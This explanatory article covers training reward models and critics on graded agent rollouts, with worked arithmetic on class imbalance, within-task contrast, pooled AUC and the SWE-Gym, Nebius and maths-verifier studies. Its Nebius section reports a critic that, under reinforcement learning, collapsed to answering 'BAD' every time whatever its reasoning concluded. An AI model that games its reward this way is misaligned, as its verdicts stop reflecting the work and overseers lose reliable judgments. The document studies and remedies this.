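# Training reward models on agent rollouts when most tasks are always passed or always failed

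## How graded rollouts train a reward model, and when they carry no contrast

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the work of another AI system. If that system is an agent, a language model that acts in many steps, the reward model scores a whole attempt at a task. A coding agent, for instance, reads files, runs commands and edits code until it ends the attempt. Researchers record each complete attempt, called a rollout (also a trajectory or episode), run automatic tests on the result and label the rollout a pass or a fail. A reward model trained on many of these graded rollouts estimates how likely a new rollout is to have succeeded. Papers also call this model a verifier or a critic.

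The most useful thing a reward model can learn is what separates a good attempt from a bad attempt at the same task, so the training data needs both. If the agent always passes or always fails a task, the grades lack this contrast and mostly reflect how hard the task is.

### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose a Python date library gets the weekday wrong in some years because its leap-year rule is faulty. An agent receives a user's bug report, a copy of the code and a terminal. It tries eight times from the same starting point, and the rollouts differ because the model's output is partly random. Three pass. Of the five failures, two repair the leap years but break the time zones, one handles the year 2000 but misses 1900, one edits nothing, and one repeats the same search command until it runs out of steps.

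The grading uses two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while pass-to-pass tests check that everything else still works. There are usually far more pass-to-pass tests. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 Python tasks built from real bug reports and code changes. An average task there has about 760 tests, of which 10 are fail-to-pass. Under the strict rule in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a rollout that does everything the task asked for still scores zero if it breaks one existing test in a hundred. Grades can also be wrong because, according to *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), tests from real repositories are often too specific and sometimes have nothing to do with the reported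 issue.

A learned score is useful even when tests can grade the training rollouts, because the tests for a new bug usually don't exist yet when the agent is working on it. A reward model needs only the rollout, so the agent can try eight times and the user gets the attempt with the highest score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did an early version of this with school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, trained a verifier on the labels, and then had it choose among 100 new solutions to each test problem.

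The other main use is to reward an agent during training, where the score replaces or supplements the test result. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses its critic to stop further attempts early and to choose which recorded rollouts to train an agent on.

### Turning grades into a loss

The plainer method is pointwise training, in which the reward model reads one rollout at a time and learns to label it pass or fail. Write q for the probability of a pass that the model predicts, and y for the grade, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The cross-entropy loss for that rollout is

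−[y log q + (1 − y) log(1 − q)]

With q = 0.8, the loss is 0.22 if the rollout passed and 1.61 if it failed, and training lowers the average loss over all rollouts. Pan and colleagues fine-tune a language model this way to answer yes or no after reading a rollout. Their score is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a variant that repeats the label at every token (word fragment) of the answer. Cobbe and colleagues found that this variant learned more slowly at first but eventually did better than predicting once, at the end of the answer.

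Pairwise training takes two rollouts, one passed and one failed, usually from the same task. The reward model gives the passed one a score a and the failed one a score b, which can be any numbers. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, converts the gap into a probability that the passed rollout is the better of the two:

e^a / (e^a + e^b) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

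*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) gives the loss for a pair of rollouts as −log σ(a − b), where a is the reward model's score for the passing rollout and b is its score for the failing one. If a is 1 higher than b, the model assigns a probability of 0.73 to the passing rollout being better, and the loss is 0.31. The weekday task has three passes and five failures, so it supplies 3 × 5 = 15 pairs.

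The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101 and 100 give the same loss as scores of 1 and 0. Anything that shifts all the scores on a task by the same amount therefore cancels. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) study this cancellation in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, using a simplified setting where the reward is the sum of a part that depends on the action and a part that depends only on the context, which for an agent would be the task. Subtracting two rewards from the same context removes the context part, however complicated it is. For a finite set of candidate models, they prove an error bound for pairwise training that does not include the error from failing to fit the context part, while their bound for pointwise training does.

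Lee and colleagues show that, for linear models, neither method is always better. Taking differences within pairs can make the estimates noisier, and removing the context part helps little if it was easy to fit. Their theorems concern squared error on numerical rewards, so they apply to pass/fail grades on agent rollouts only by analogy.

Pairwise training within tasks also requires mixed tasks, which have at least one pass and one fail in the dataset. A uniform task, whose rollouts all passed or all failed, supplies no pairs, and it drops out of any likelihood computed within tasks for much the same reason. Pointwise training still uses uniform tasks, since eight failures provide eight labels, but it is less clear what a model learns from those labels. By comparison with passes on other tasks, it might learn that an agent repeating one command is likely to fail. It might equally learn that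 bug reports about time zones tend to end in failure, since both patterns lower the loss.

### Measuring a reward model

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen passed rollout scores above a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as one half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Most papers pool the rollouts of all tasks before drawing the pair. Shum and colleagues, for example, compute pooled AUC over 32 rollouts on each of 500 tasks. Within-task AUC compares only rollouts of the same task.

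Calibration error, often measured as expected calibration error (ECE), is how far a model's predicted pass probabilities are from actual pass rates. The evaluator groups rollouts with similar predictions, finds the gap between each group's average prediction and its pass rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model predicts 0.9 for a group of rollouts and 60% of them passed, the gap is 0.3.

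Best-of-k is the success rate when the reward model picks one of k rollouts for each task. Its ceiling is the share of tasks with at least one pass among the k rollouts, which Pan and colleagues call Pass@k. If a task's rollouts all pass or all fail, the choice doesn't affect the result, so Wang and colleagues report their critic's gain from selection over tasks with both passes and failures.

These measures can disagree. Shum and colleagues compared two reward models that were almost equally good at picking the best of k attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points over a single attempt. Their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one model's calibration error was about three times the other's. An agent trained with the better-calibrated model as its reward improved steadily, while training with the other became unstable and collapsed. With only two models, it is unclear whether calibration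 or AUC made the difference, but the result is a good reason not to judge a reward model by best-of-k alone.

### How often a task has both outcomes

Suppose an agent passes a task with probability p, its pass rate, and makes n independent attempts. All n pass with probability p^n, and all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the task is mixed, so

chance of a mixed task = 1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

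Now let k stand for the number of passes among the n rollouts (not, as in best-of-k, the number of candidates). Each of the k passes can pair with each of the n − k failures, which makes k(n − k) pairs. To get the expected number before anyone has run the agent, pick two different rollouts in order. The probability that the first passes and the second fails is p(1 − p), and there are n(n − 1) ways to pick them, so

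expected pairs = n(n − 1)p(1 − p)

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, derive the same formulas for agent training, where they face the same problem: in methods that compare each rollout with the others on its task, a group with identical grades gives no signal. For eight rollouts the formulas give:

| Pass rate p | Chance of a mixed task | Expected pairs |
|---|---|---|
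| 0.02 | 15% | 1.1 |
| 0.125 | 66% | 6.1 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 10.5 |
| 0.50 | 99% | 14.0 |
| 0.95 | 34% | 2.7 |

Both quantities peak at p = 0.5 and fall off symmetrically, so a task with a 2% pass rate yields as few pairs on average as one with a 98% pass rate. The peak is fairly flat, so there is little reason to insist on a pass rate of exactly 50%. In a group of eight rollouts, an even split gives 16 pairs, three or five passes give 15, and one or seven give 7.

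Real tasks often have pass rates near 0 or 1. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 human-checked coding tasks. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026), 26 of them were solved by none of the 175 submitted systems, and 67 were solved by fewer than 5% of the systems. Those counts compare different systems, but repeated attempts by one agent also often all pass or all fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found both outcomes in only 22% to 41% of agent–task combinations, depending on the collection. It also cautions that this share depends on the number of attempts recorded, as the formula implies, so it is not a fixed property of the tasks.

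More attempts per task help, but the number of pairs overstates how much. If each task has a 2% pass rate and the budget is 3,200 rollouts, 400 tasks with eight attempts each yield about 60 mixed tasks and 440 pass-fail pairs, while 100 tasks with 32 attempts each yield about 48 mixed tasks and 1,940 pairs. The second plan produces more than four times as many pairs from the same 64 expected passes because it pairs each pass with more failures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the same difficulty with human preference data. Comparisons that share a prompt are highly correlated, a model can overfit to them, and prompts with many comparisons dominate the loss unless the trainer averages within each prompt.

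### A high score for recognising the task

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy tasks, which the agent passes 90% of the time, and hard tasks, which it passes 10% of the time. A reward model that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones gives every rollout on an easy task 0.9 and every rollout on a hard task 0.1, whatever the agent did.

Half of all rollouts pass. Of the passed rollouts, 90% come from easy tasks, and of the failed ones, 90% come from hard tasks. Drawing one of each gives four cases:

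| Passed rollout from | Failed rollout from | Share of draws | Credit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy task | hard task | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| easy task | easy task | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | ½ | 0.045 |
| hard task | hard task | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | ½ | 0.045 |
| hard task | easy task | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to a pooled AUC of 0.90. Within any single task, all the scores are equal, so every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.50.

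Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a real example from the web framework Django, where one agent solved one task nine times out of ten and another task once out of ten. Scoring each rollout by its task's pass rate alone gives the same 0.90 and 0.50.

This model does well on calibration and cross-entropy loss, even though it gives every rollout of a task the same score. Its calibration is perfect, because rollouts it scores at 0.9 pass 90% of the time. Its cross-entropy loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 of a model that outputs 0.5 for everything. Best-of-k and the Bradley–Terry loss on same-task pairs do reveal the problem. With eight tied candidates, the best-of-k pick is random, so the success rate stays at 50%, while a perfect reward model would reach 78%. The Bradley–Terry loss is 0.69, the value for pure guessing, because the score gap in each pair is zero.

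The reason pooled AUC hides so much is a matter of counting. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes it as a weighted average:

pooled AUC = w × within-task AUC + (1 − w) × between-task AUC

Here w is the share of pass–fail comparisons in which both rollouts belong to the same task. For the two Django tasks, that is 18 of the 100 comparisons. With 250 tasks of each kind and ten attempts at each, the share falls to 0.07%. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured almost exactly this share in ten attempts at each of 500 coding tasks. At that share, raising within-task AUC from 0.5 to 1.0 would raise pooled AUC by less than 0.0004.

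This matters for actual predictors, though the best evidence comes from models simpler than a fine-tuned reward model. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used features of the full rollout, such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions, to predict outcomes in a collection of 6,727 rollouts by 17 different models. The pooled AUC was 0.726 and the within-task AUC was 0.587, so the features carried some information about the attempt, but far less than the pooled figure suggests. In mathematics, Bulut rebuilt a published method that predicts whether a solution will be correct from a model's internal activity after its first few tokens, and got 0.849 pooled and 0.496 within problems. A reward model has an easier task because it reads the finished attempt.

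Datasets that combine several agents or benchmarks allow further shortcuts. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.715 for a predictor that assigns every task the same difficulty and so relies only on which agent is stronger. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raises the AUC to 0.806.

Knowing how difficult tasks are is still useful for deciding which ones deserve more attempts. It doesn't help in choosing among attempts at one task. It also doesn't help agent training that compares each rollout with others on the same task, because a reward that is the same for the whole group cancels out. The AUC gap that Shum and colleagues found between their two reward models is pooled across tasks, so it could reflect better judgment of attempts, better judgment of tasks, or both.

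### Three shortages

A set of graded rollouts can be unbalanced in at least three senses, and fixing one imbalance may not fix the others. Holding the size constant at 100 tasks with eight rollouts each makes them easier to compare.

The most visible problem is having too few passes overall. If the agent passes each task 2% of the time, the 800 rollouts contain about 16 passes, and the class ratio (passes to failures) is 1 to 49. A reward model that always predicts "fail" is right 98% of the time. Discarding failures until the counts match makes the ratio 1 to 1, but still leaves only about 16 passes to learn from.

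A dataset can have plenty of passes and still have too few mixed tasks, meaning tasks with both passes and failures. If an agent attempts 100 tasks eight times each, always passing 50 and always failing the other 50, the dataset has 400 passes and 400 failures but no pass–fail pairs within a task. Pointwise training can then drive its loss towards zero by memorising which tasks the agent passes. If the pass rates are 95% and 5% instead, about 34 tasks are mixed and there are about 270 pairs. If the agent passes every task half the time, about 99 tasks are mixed and there are about 1,400 pairs. All three cases have the same expected class ratio, so the ratio can't be used to detect a shortage of mixed tasks.

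A reward model may learn little even from 1,400 pairs if the failures are too easy to spot. If the agent edited nothing in every failed rollout, the model only has to learn to detect whether there is an edit, and the pairs soon contribute almost no gradient. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, the size of a pair's gradient with respect to the score gap is 1 − σ(a − b), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.007 once the gap reaches 5. Cross-entropy behaves similarly, because the size of its gradient with respect to the score is the difference between the predicted probability and the grade.

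Crude failures like these were common in the agents of 2024. Before any fine-tuning, the smallest model Pan and colleagues tested (7 billion parameters) left the code untouched in 46% of its rollouts on SWE-bench Verified and got stuck repeating an action in 40%. Their largest (32 billion) left the code untouched in under 10% but got stuck in 29%. Stronger agents presumably fail in less obvious ways, which would make their failures better training data but harder to grade correctly.

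Such a dataset lacks near misses, which are failures that differ little from a success, like the weekday fix that handles 2000 correctly but not 1900. A hard negative is a failed rollout that the current reward model scores highly. The two often overlap, but only hard negatives depend on the reward model. They matter most in best-of-k, which selects the highest-scoring candidate, because one failure with an inflated score is enough to lose a task that had a good candidate. Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier's picks improved up to 400 candidates per problem and then got worse, which they attributed to wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. They also suspected that verifiers often rely on "relatively coarse heuristics", since a small verifier paired with a large solution-writing model did much better than the reverse.

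A stronger agent can produce more pass-fail pairs on some tasks and fewer on others. Raising a task's pass rate from 2% to 50% yields more passes and more pairs. The same agent may raise another task from 50% to 95%, where passes are plentiful but only a third of such tasks still have both passes and failures. Switching to harder tasks lowers the pass rate again but may add some that no attempt will ever pass. Pass rates also don't distinguish failures that were near misses from empty edits.

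## SWE-Gym and Nebius: two coding datasets where most attempts failed

The coding agents of 2024 failed most of their tasks, so few of the rollouts available for training reward models were passes. To deal with this, Pan and colleagues trained their SWE-Gym reward model on equal numbers of passes and failures. Nebius, a cloud computing company, did the same, but only after its reward model had learned to output "BAD" for everything.

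### SWE-Gym: 1,318 passes and as many failures

SWE-Gym, released in December 2024, has 2,438 tasks from 11 open-source Python projects. Pan and colleagues first ran two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in OpenHands, an open-source framework that gives a model a terminal and a file editor. They passed 491 times and failed 5,557 times, a pass rate of 8%. The team then fine-tuned an open model with 32 billion parameters on the 491 passes and had it attempt every task six times. It passed 868 of about 14,600 attempts, or 6%.

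For the reward model, the team kept only rollouts of up to 32,000 tokens. That left 443 passes from the commercial models and 875 from the fine-tuned one (the paper gives both 868 and 875 for this source). They randomly drew as many failures as passes from each source, for a total of 2,636 rollouts. About 93% of the roughly 19,000 failures went unused.

Few tasks have both passes and failures, despite the equal counts. GPT-4o tried every task twice, but GPT-4o and Claude together solved only 294 of the 2,438. Even allowing for attempts lost to infrastructure errors, well over half of their failures must come from tasks that neither model solved, so those failures have no pass on the same task to compare them with. Pass rates also differ between projects. The data-analysis library pandas supplies nearly a third of the tasks but only 70 of the 491 passes, so a reward model could lower its loss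 by learning that pandas tasks tend to fail.

Many of the failures were also easy to recognise by their length. At least a quarter of the failed rollouts from the commercial models ended within nine messages, while about 95% of the passed ones had 19 or more.

### Scoring with YES and NO

The reward model that Pan and colleagues trained answers YES or NO, and its score is the share of YES in the two answers' combined probability. If YES has probability 0.60 and NO has 0.20, with the rest spread over other tokens, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Written with the log probabilities ℓ of the two answers, this is

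score = e^(ℓ_yes) / (e^(ℓ_yes) + e^(ℓ_no)) = σ(ℓ_yes − ℓ_no)

A model trained on yes-or-no labels still gives a graded score, so it can pick a clear best from eight rollouts even when it would answer NO to all of them. But half the training rollouts were passes, while the agent passes about 6% of the time on these tasks, so the scores will tend to be too high. A uniform shift wouldn't change which rollout scores highest, but the scores would need correcting before anyone read them as probabilities.

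On SWE-bench Verified, the fine-tuned agent solved 20.6% of tasks with one attempt. When the reward model chose among eight attempts per task, the agent solved 29.8%. At least one of the eight attempts passed on 37.8% of tasks, so the reward model captured a little over half of the possible gain. On about 40 of the 500 tasks, it chose a failing attempt when a passing one was available. With 16 attempts, the agent solved 32.0% of tasks, and at least one attempt passed on 42.8%.

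That best result came from LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model fixed. Training all the weights gave 27.2%. The paper suggests that LoRA may have limited overfitting, which is plausible with 2,636 examples. A reward model trained only on the commercial models' rollouts levelled off at around 22%, while one trained on both sources of rollouts reached about 27%.

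### Easy tasks supply most of the passes

More attempts per task will solve some new tasks, but they add passes on easy tasks much faster. In 30 attempts, a task with a 50% pass rate yields about 15 passes, while a task with a 2% pass rate yields fewer than one on average.

Pan and colleagues had this problem with a 7-billion-parameter agent in MoatlessTools, a framework that takes the model through fixed stages of work. The agent made 30 attempts at each of 230 relatively easy SWE-Gym tasks and passed 172 times. The paper reports how many rollouts remain under different per-task limits, and those counts imply that ten tasks had one pass each and six had two. The other 150 passes, 87% of the total, came from 20 tasks, fewer than a tenth of those attempted.

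Their remedy was to keep at most two passes per task, preferring those that took the agent the fewest turns. They tested several limits by fine-tuning the 7B agent on the passes that remained and running it on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite:

| Passes kept per task | Training rollouts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 0 | 7.0% |
| At most 1 | 36 | 9.0% |
| At most 2 | 62 | 9.7% |
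| At most 3 | 82 | 7.7% |
| All | 172 | 9.3% |

The results with a limit of two and with no limit differ by one task out of 300, which looks like noise. So does the dip at three, since the results on either side are better. The 62 rollouts spread over more tasks seem to have been about as useful as all 172, and training on them took less compute.

These results are for the agent, which learns by imitating passes. SWE-Gym also applied the limit of two when training reward models for MoatlessTools, again with an equal number of failures. With eight candidates per task, the 32B reward model raised the 32B agent's success rate from 19.7% to 26.3%, and the 7B reward model raised the 7B agent's from 10% to 13.3%. No reward model was trained without the limit for comparison, so it's unclear how much the limit contributed. The OpenHands reward model that reached 29.8% was trained on all the passes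 within the length limit.

On its own, the limit may not help a reward model much, because it only affects passes. Suppose a reward-model dataset drew on the 7B agent's 6,900 attempts, using the 62 passes left after capping and 62 randomly chosen failures. The agent never solved 194 of the 230 tasks, and those tasks account for 5,820 of its 6,728 failures, so about 54 of the 62 sampled failures would come from them. A reward model could still classify most of this balanced, capped dataset correctly by recognising the task. Drawing the failures from the solved tasks would remove that shortcut.

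### Nebius: a critic that always answered "BAD"

Nebius began with a critic that reads a rollout and outputs a number directly. *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* (2024) describes training this critic on 8,300 passed and 12,700 failed rollouts. The critic helped choose among attempts, but adding more attempts sometimes made the result worse. Nebius attributed this to unusual failed rollouts that the critic scored too highly, which are more likely to appear as the number of attempts grows.

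The follow-up, Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents* (2025), tested a language model that writes out its reasoning and then labels a rollout GOOD or BAD. The paper started with a 32B reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With a prompt alone, the model had high recall (it called most of the passed rollouts GOOD) but low precision (many of the rollouts it called GOOD had failed), even though the prompt told it to answer BAD whenever there was reason for doubt.

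Nebius then trained the critic by reinforcement learning, which samples answers from a model and makes the higher-reward ones more likely. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The critic soon answered BAD every time, regardless of what it had concluded in its reasoning.

The cause was the class ratio. Nebius reports only that failures greatly outnumbered passes in the training data, so take 90% as an illustration. Answering BAD every time then earns 0.9 on average. Compare a critic with some real skill, which recognises 60% of the passes and 85% of the failures. It earns

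0.1 × 0.60 + 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.825

which is less than the constant answer earns. The critic would have to become much better before its skill paid off. For scale, Nebius' *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents* (2024) describes a public release of 80,036 rollouts, of which 66,647 failed. On that mix, the constant answer would earn 0.83 and the skilled critic 0.81.

The training method also makes it hard for the critic to stop giving the same answer every time. For each rollout, the critic produces eight verdicts, and the trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each verdict's reward. If all eight verdicts are BAD, their rewards are equal, every difference is zero, and the critic learns nothing from that rollout. Once the chance of a GOOD verdict has fallen to 1%, about 92% of groups contain no GOOD. Pairwise training similarly learns nothing from tasks whose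 rollouts all pass or all fail, but here the identical outcomes are the critic's own verdicts.

Most of the remaining groups push the model in the wrong direction, away from GOOD. A single GOOD on a passed rollout earns 1 against a group average of 1/8, so it is reinforced by +7/8. A single GOOD on a failed rollout earns 0 against an average of 7/8, so it is discouraged by −7/8. If the verdict no longer depends on the reasoning, a stray GOOD is no more likely on a pass than on a failure, so with 90% failures it is discouraged nine times as often as it is reinforced.

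Verifiers for mathematics have collapsed in the same way. *Critique to Verify* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) trained a verifier on data in which about 75% of solutions were wrong, and the verifier drifted towards labelling every solution wrong. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. The verifier in *RL Tango* (2025) collapsed this way too, early in training, when the model writing the solutions got most of them wrong.

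*RL Tango* keeps all the data and weights each solution in inverse proportion to the square root of its class's size. With 900 wrong solutions and 100 right ones, each wrong solution gets a weight of 1/30 and each right one gets 1/10, so the classes have total weights of 30 and 10. This reduces the imbalance from 9:1 to 3:1, which was apparently enough to prevent the collapse.

### What balancing fixed and what it left

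Nebius balanced its dataset so that half the rollouts passed, and the collapse went away. On the balanced data, a critic that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, while the skilled critic from the example scores 0.725.

The arithmetic is clearest for one pass and one failure taken together. If the critic answers GOOD with probability g₁ on the pass and g₀ on the failure, its expected reward for the two is

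g₁ + (1 − g₀) = 1 + (g₁ − g₀)

A general increase in GOOD answers cancels out, so only the difference between the two rollouts counts. *CoVerRL* (2026) similarly argues that balancing right and wrong samples acts as a hidden form of preference training, though it still balances them when it trains a verifier.

Balancing made it possible to train the critic, but its precision and recall were hardly better than those of the untrained model with a prompt alone.

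Part of the reason may be that g₁ and g₀ can differ because the two rollouts come from different tasks. If the passes mostly come from easy tasks and the failures from hard ones, a model can still earn reward by recognising the task, even when the dataset has equal numbers of passes and failures. *Heimdall* (Shi and Jin, 2025) describes this problem in a verifier for competition mathematics. Shi and Jin sampled 16 solutions to each problem and found that problems with only right or only wrong solutions tend to teach the verifier how hard a problem is. When they removed those problems, the verifier became more accurate, and its lead over a version trained on everything grew during training. Removing them changed which problems the verifier saw, which a one-to-one ratio of passes to failures doesn't control.

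Nebius's own earlier work shows a slight sign of the same thing. *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) tracked its critic's scores from the start of each rollout to the end. Rollouts that went on to pass already had slightly higher average scores at the very beginning, when the critic had little information beyond the task description. The gap widened as the agent worked, so this critic also learned about the attempts.

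Balancing also leaves in place some obvious signs of failure in the public release. According to Nebius, the agent formally submitted its work in 94.6% of the passed rollouts and 57.6% of the failed ones. A reward model that checked only whether the agent had submitted would get a pooled AUC of about 0.69.

### Making a wrong "GOOD" more expensive

To guard against highly scored failures in best-of-k, Nebius trained two more critics with rewards that punish a wrong GOOD more than a wrong BAD:

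| Critic | GOOD, passed | GOOD, failed | BAD, failed | BAD, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Precision | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| More precision | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

These numbers fix how confident a critic should be before it answers GOOD. Let p be the probability that the rollout passed, given everything the critic can see. In all three rows, BAD earns 1 − p on average, because it pays 1 for a failure and nothing for a pass. GOOD pays off when it earns more than that:

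- Balanced: p > 1 − p, so p must exceed 0.50.
- Precision: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − p) > 1 − p. This simplifies to 2.3p > 1.5, so p must exceed about 0.65.
- More precision: 0.5p − (1 − p) > 1 − p. This simplifies to 2.5p > 2, so p must exceed 0.80.

Here, p is the probability of a pass in the training mix. If half the rollouts in that mix pass, a critic with no information about a rollout should set p to 0.50 and, under either of the stricter schemes, answer BAD.

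So the stricter rewards bring back some of the pressure toward BAD that balancing removed. Under "more precision", switching from BAD to GOOD gains 0.5 on a pass and loses 2 on a failure, a ratio of 1 to 4. Under the original reward, the switch gains 1 on a pass and loses 1 on a failure, so total gains and losses have the same ratio on data with four failures for every pass. In expectation, the "more precision" reward on balanced data is therefore the same objective as the original reward on data with 80% failures, apart from a constant and the overall scale.

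Yet Nebius got working critics from the stricter rewards, presumably still on balanced data. Perhaps the original dataset had well over 80% failures. It may also matter that balancing the dataset puts more passes in each training batch. Nebius used batches of 32 rollouts, which would include 16 passes in a balanced set but only about three in a set with 90% failures. Nebius didn't run the comparison that would settle this.

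The rewards did shift the critics towards higher precision and lower recall. One of the two critics also had a better combination of precision and recall than the older critic that outputs a number.

### Choosing among ten attempts

Nebius then tested the critics on their intended use, choosing among attempts at the same task. An agent made ten attempts at each of 50 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Verified, and each critic picked one attempt per task. A single GOOD or BAD verdict is too coarse for choosing among ten attempts, so Nebius ran the critic ten times on each attempt and used the share of GOOD verdicts as the score. Selection improved with more critic runs per attempt, up to about 20.

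The prompted critic, with high recall and low precision, picked rollouts about as well as a trained critic with high precision and low recall, but they succeeded on different tasks. On some tasks, the trained critic scored every attempt zero and so couldn't choose between them, while the prompted critic found the one that passed. On others, the prompted critic gave high scores to several failed attempts, and the trained critic picked the correct one.

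That makes sense, because only the order of the scores within a task affects which attempt is picked. A critic can score every attempt too high and still rank the best one first. Precision and recall depend on the cutoff between GOOD and BAD, and they pool all the tasks.

The other trained precision critic did best. The balanced critic did worst, which Nebius attributes to too many false positives without enough recall to make up for them. Too little contrast within tasks could also explain this, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

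With 50 tasks, each one counts for two percentage points. Zainullina and colleagues ran an earlier Nebius agent on the same tasks. It passed 16.2% of the time, or 22.8% when it could start over after an attempt that ended without a submission. Even with those restarts, it solved only 54% of the tasks at least once in 15 attempts each. If the agent in the critic test was similar, about half the tasks had no passing attempt for a critic to choose, and the comparison depends on the other 25 or so. On that evidence, it is believable that very different critics can choose about equally well, but the exact order of the critics is less certain.

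The precision critics did have an advantage when Nebius tested all the critics on unfamiliar rollouts, which came from a different agent framework running different models. They chose better attempts than both the prompted critic and the older numerical critic, although only slightly better with a stronger agent. With that agent, the prompted critic did no better than picking at random.

Any critic that only reads the rollout would probably have missed some mistakes. In one case, the agent had to change the arguments that a Django function accepts. It changed the function and tested it successfully, but it never found a wrapper in another file that needed the same change. The task's tests called the wrapper, so the attempt failed. Nothing in the rollout mentioned the wrapper, so the critic could only have predicted the failure by marking down every attempt in which the agent hadn't searched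 the whole codebase. Nebius expected such a rule to reject too many good attempts by the agents of the time.

### When passes stopped being scarce

Stronger agents soon changed the class ratio. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* (2025) describes a newer collection, made with a much more capable open model, and gives counts for the older datasets as well:

| Rollouts | Total | Passed | Tasks solved at least once | Passes per solved task |
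|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym, commercial models | 6,048 | 491 (8%) | 294 | 1.7 |
| Nebius, 2024 | 80,036 | 13,389 (17%) | 838 | 16.0 |
| Nebius, 2025 | 67,074 | 32,161 (48%) | 3,792 | 8.5 |

The 2024 collection has 27 times as many passes as SWE-Gym's commercial rollouts but fewer than three times as many solved tasks. Nebius noticed this build-up of easy passes when it trained its own agent in 2024, so it kept only the 30 shortest passes per task. SWE-Gym used a stricter limit of two per task.

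The 2025 collection is close to balanced without resampling, so a critic trained on it would gain little by always answering BAD. But we can't tell from the pass rate alone how many of its tasks have both passing and failing attempts.

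## Mathematics rollouts balanced by problem or across the whole dataset

Nebius balanced passes and failures across its critic's whole training set, without controlling which tasks they came from. A stricter option is to balance each task separately. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared both methods on one collection of mathematics rollouts, along with no balancing and training on pass–fail pairs. Training on pairs did best, followed by balancing each problem, no balancing, and balancing the whole dataset, though the gaps are small.

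### Four ways to use the same solutions

The team took about 33,000 maths problems and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write eight solutions to each. They graded every solution by its final answer. Each solution is a rollout, though a short one without tools. The four training methods were:

- **Paired:** match each correct solution with an incorrect one and apply the Bradley–Terry loss to their scores.
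- **Pointwise, unbalanced:** apply the cross-entropy loss to every solution.
- **Pointwise, balanced across the dataset:** discard solutions at random from the larger class until the dataset has as many correct solutions as incorrect ones.
- **Pointwise, balanced by problem:** use equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem.

The reward model is itself a language model, which starts as a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its score for a solution depends on how much more likely the solution has become since training began:

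score = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the original model)

Here β is a constant, set to 0.05. The same formula can score a single step of a solution, which is the paper's main interest because it removes the need for step-by-step labels. To choose among candidates, Yuan and colleagues ranked each solution by its lowest-scoring step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) criticises the approach for a possible mismatch between training, which fits the score of a whole solution, and selection, which relies on the scores of its parts. The selection results are therefore a somewhat indirect test of what each loss taught the model.

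The test used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with candidates from three different models. Each figure below is the percentage of problems solved, averaged over choosing from 4, 16 and 64 candidates:

| Training method | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one attempt | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | 39.1 |
| Paired | 23.9 | 55.5 | 71.7 | 50.4 |
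| Pointwise, unbalanced | 23.6 | 53.3 | 68.3 | 48.4 |
| Pointwise, balanced across the dataset | 22.9 | 53.1 | 67.5 | 47.8 |
| Pointwise, balanced by problem | 22.1 | 54.1 | 70.9 | 49.0 |

On a 500-problem test, one problem is worth 0.2 percentage points. Compared with no balancing, balancing by problem solved about three more problems per test, and balancing the whole dataset solved about three fewer. The paper gives one result per method with no error bars, and a second training run could easily reverse a three-problem difference. Even the gap between the best and worst methods, 2.6 points, is only 13 problems.

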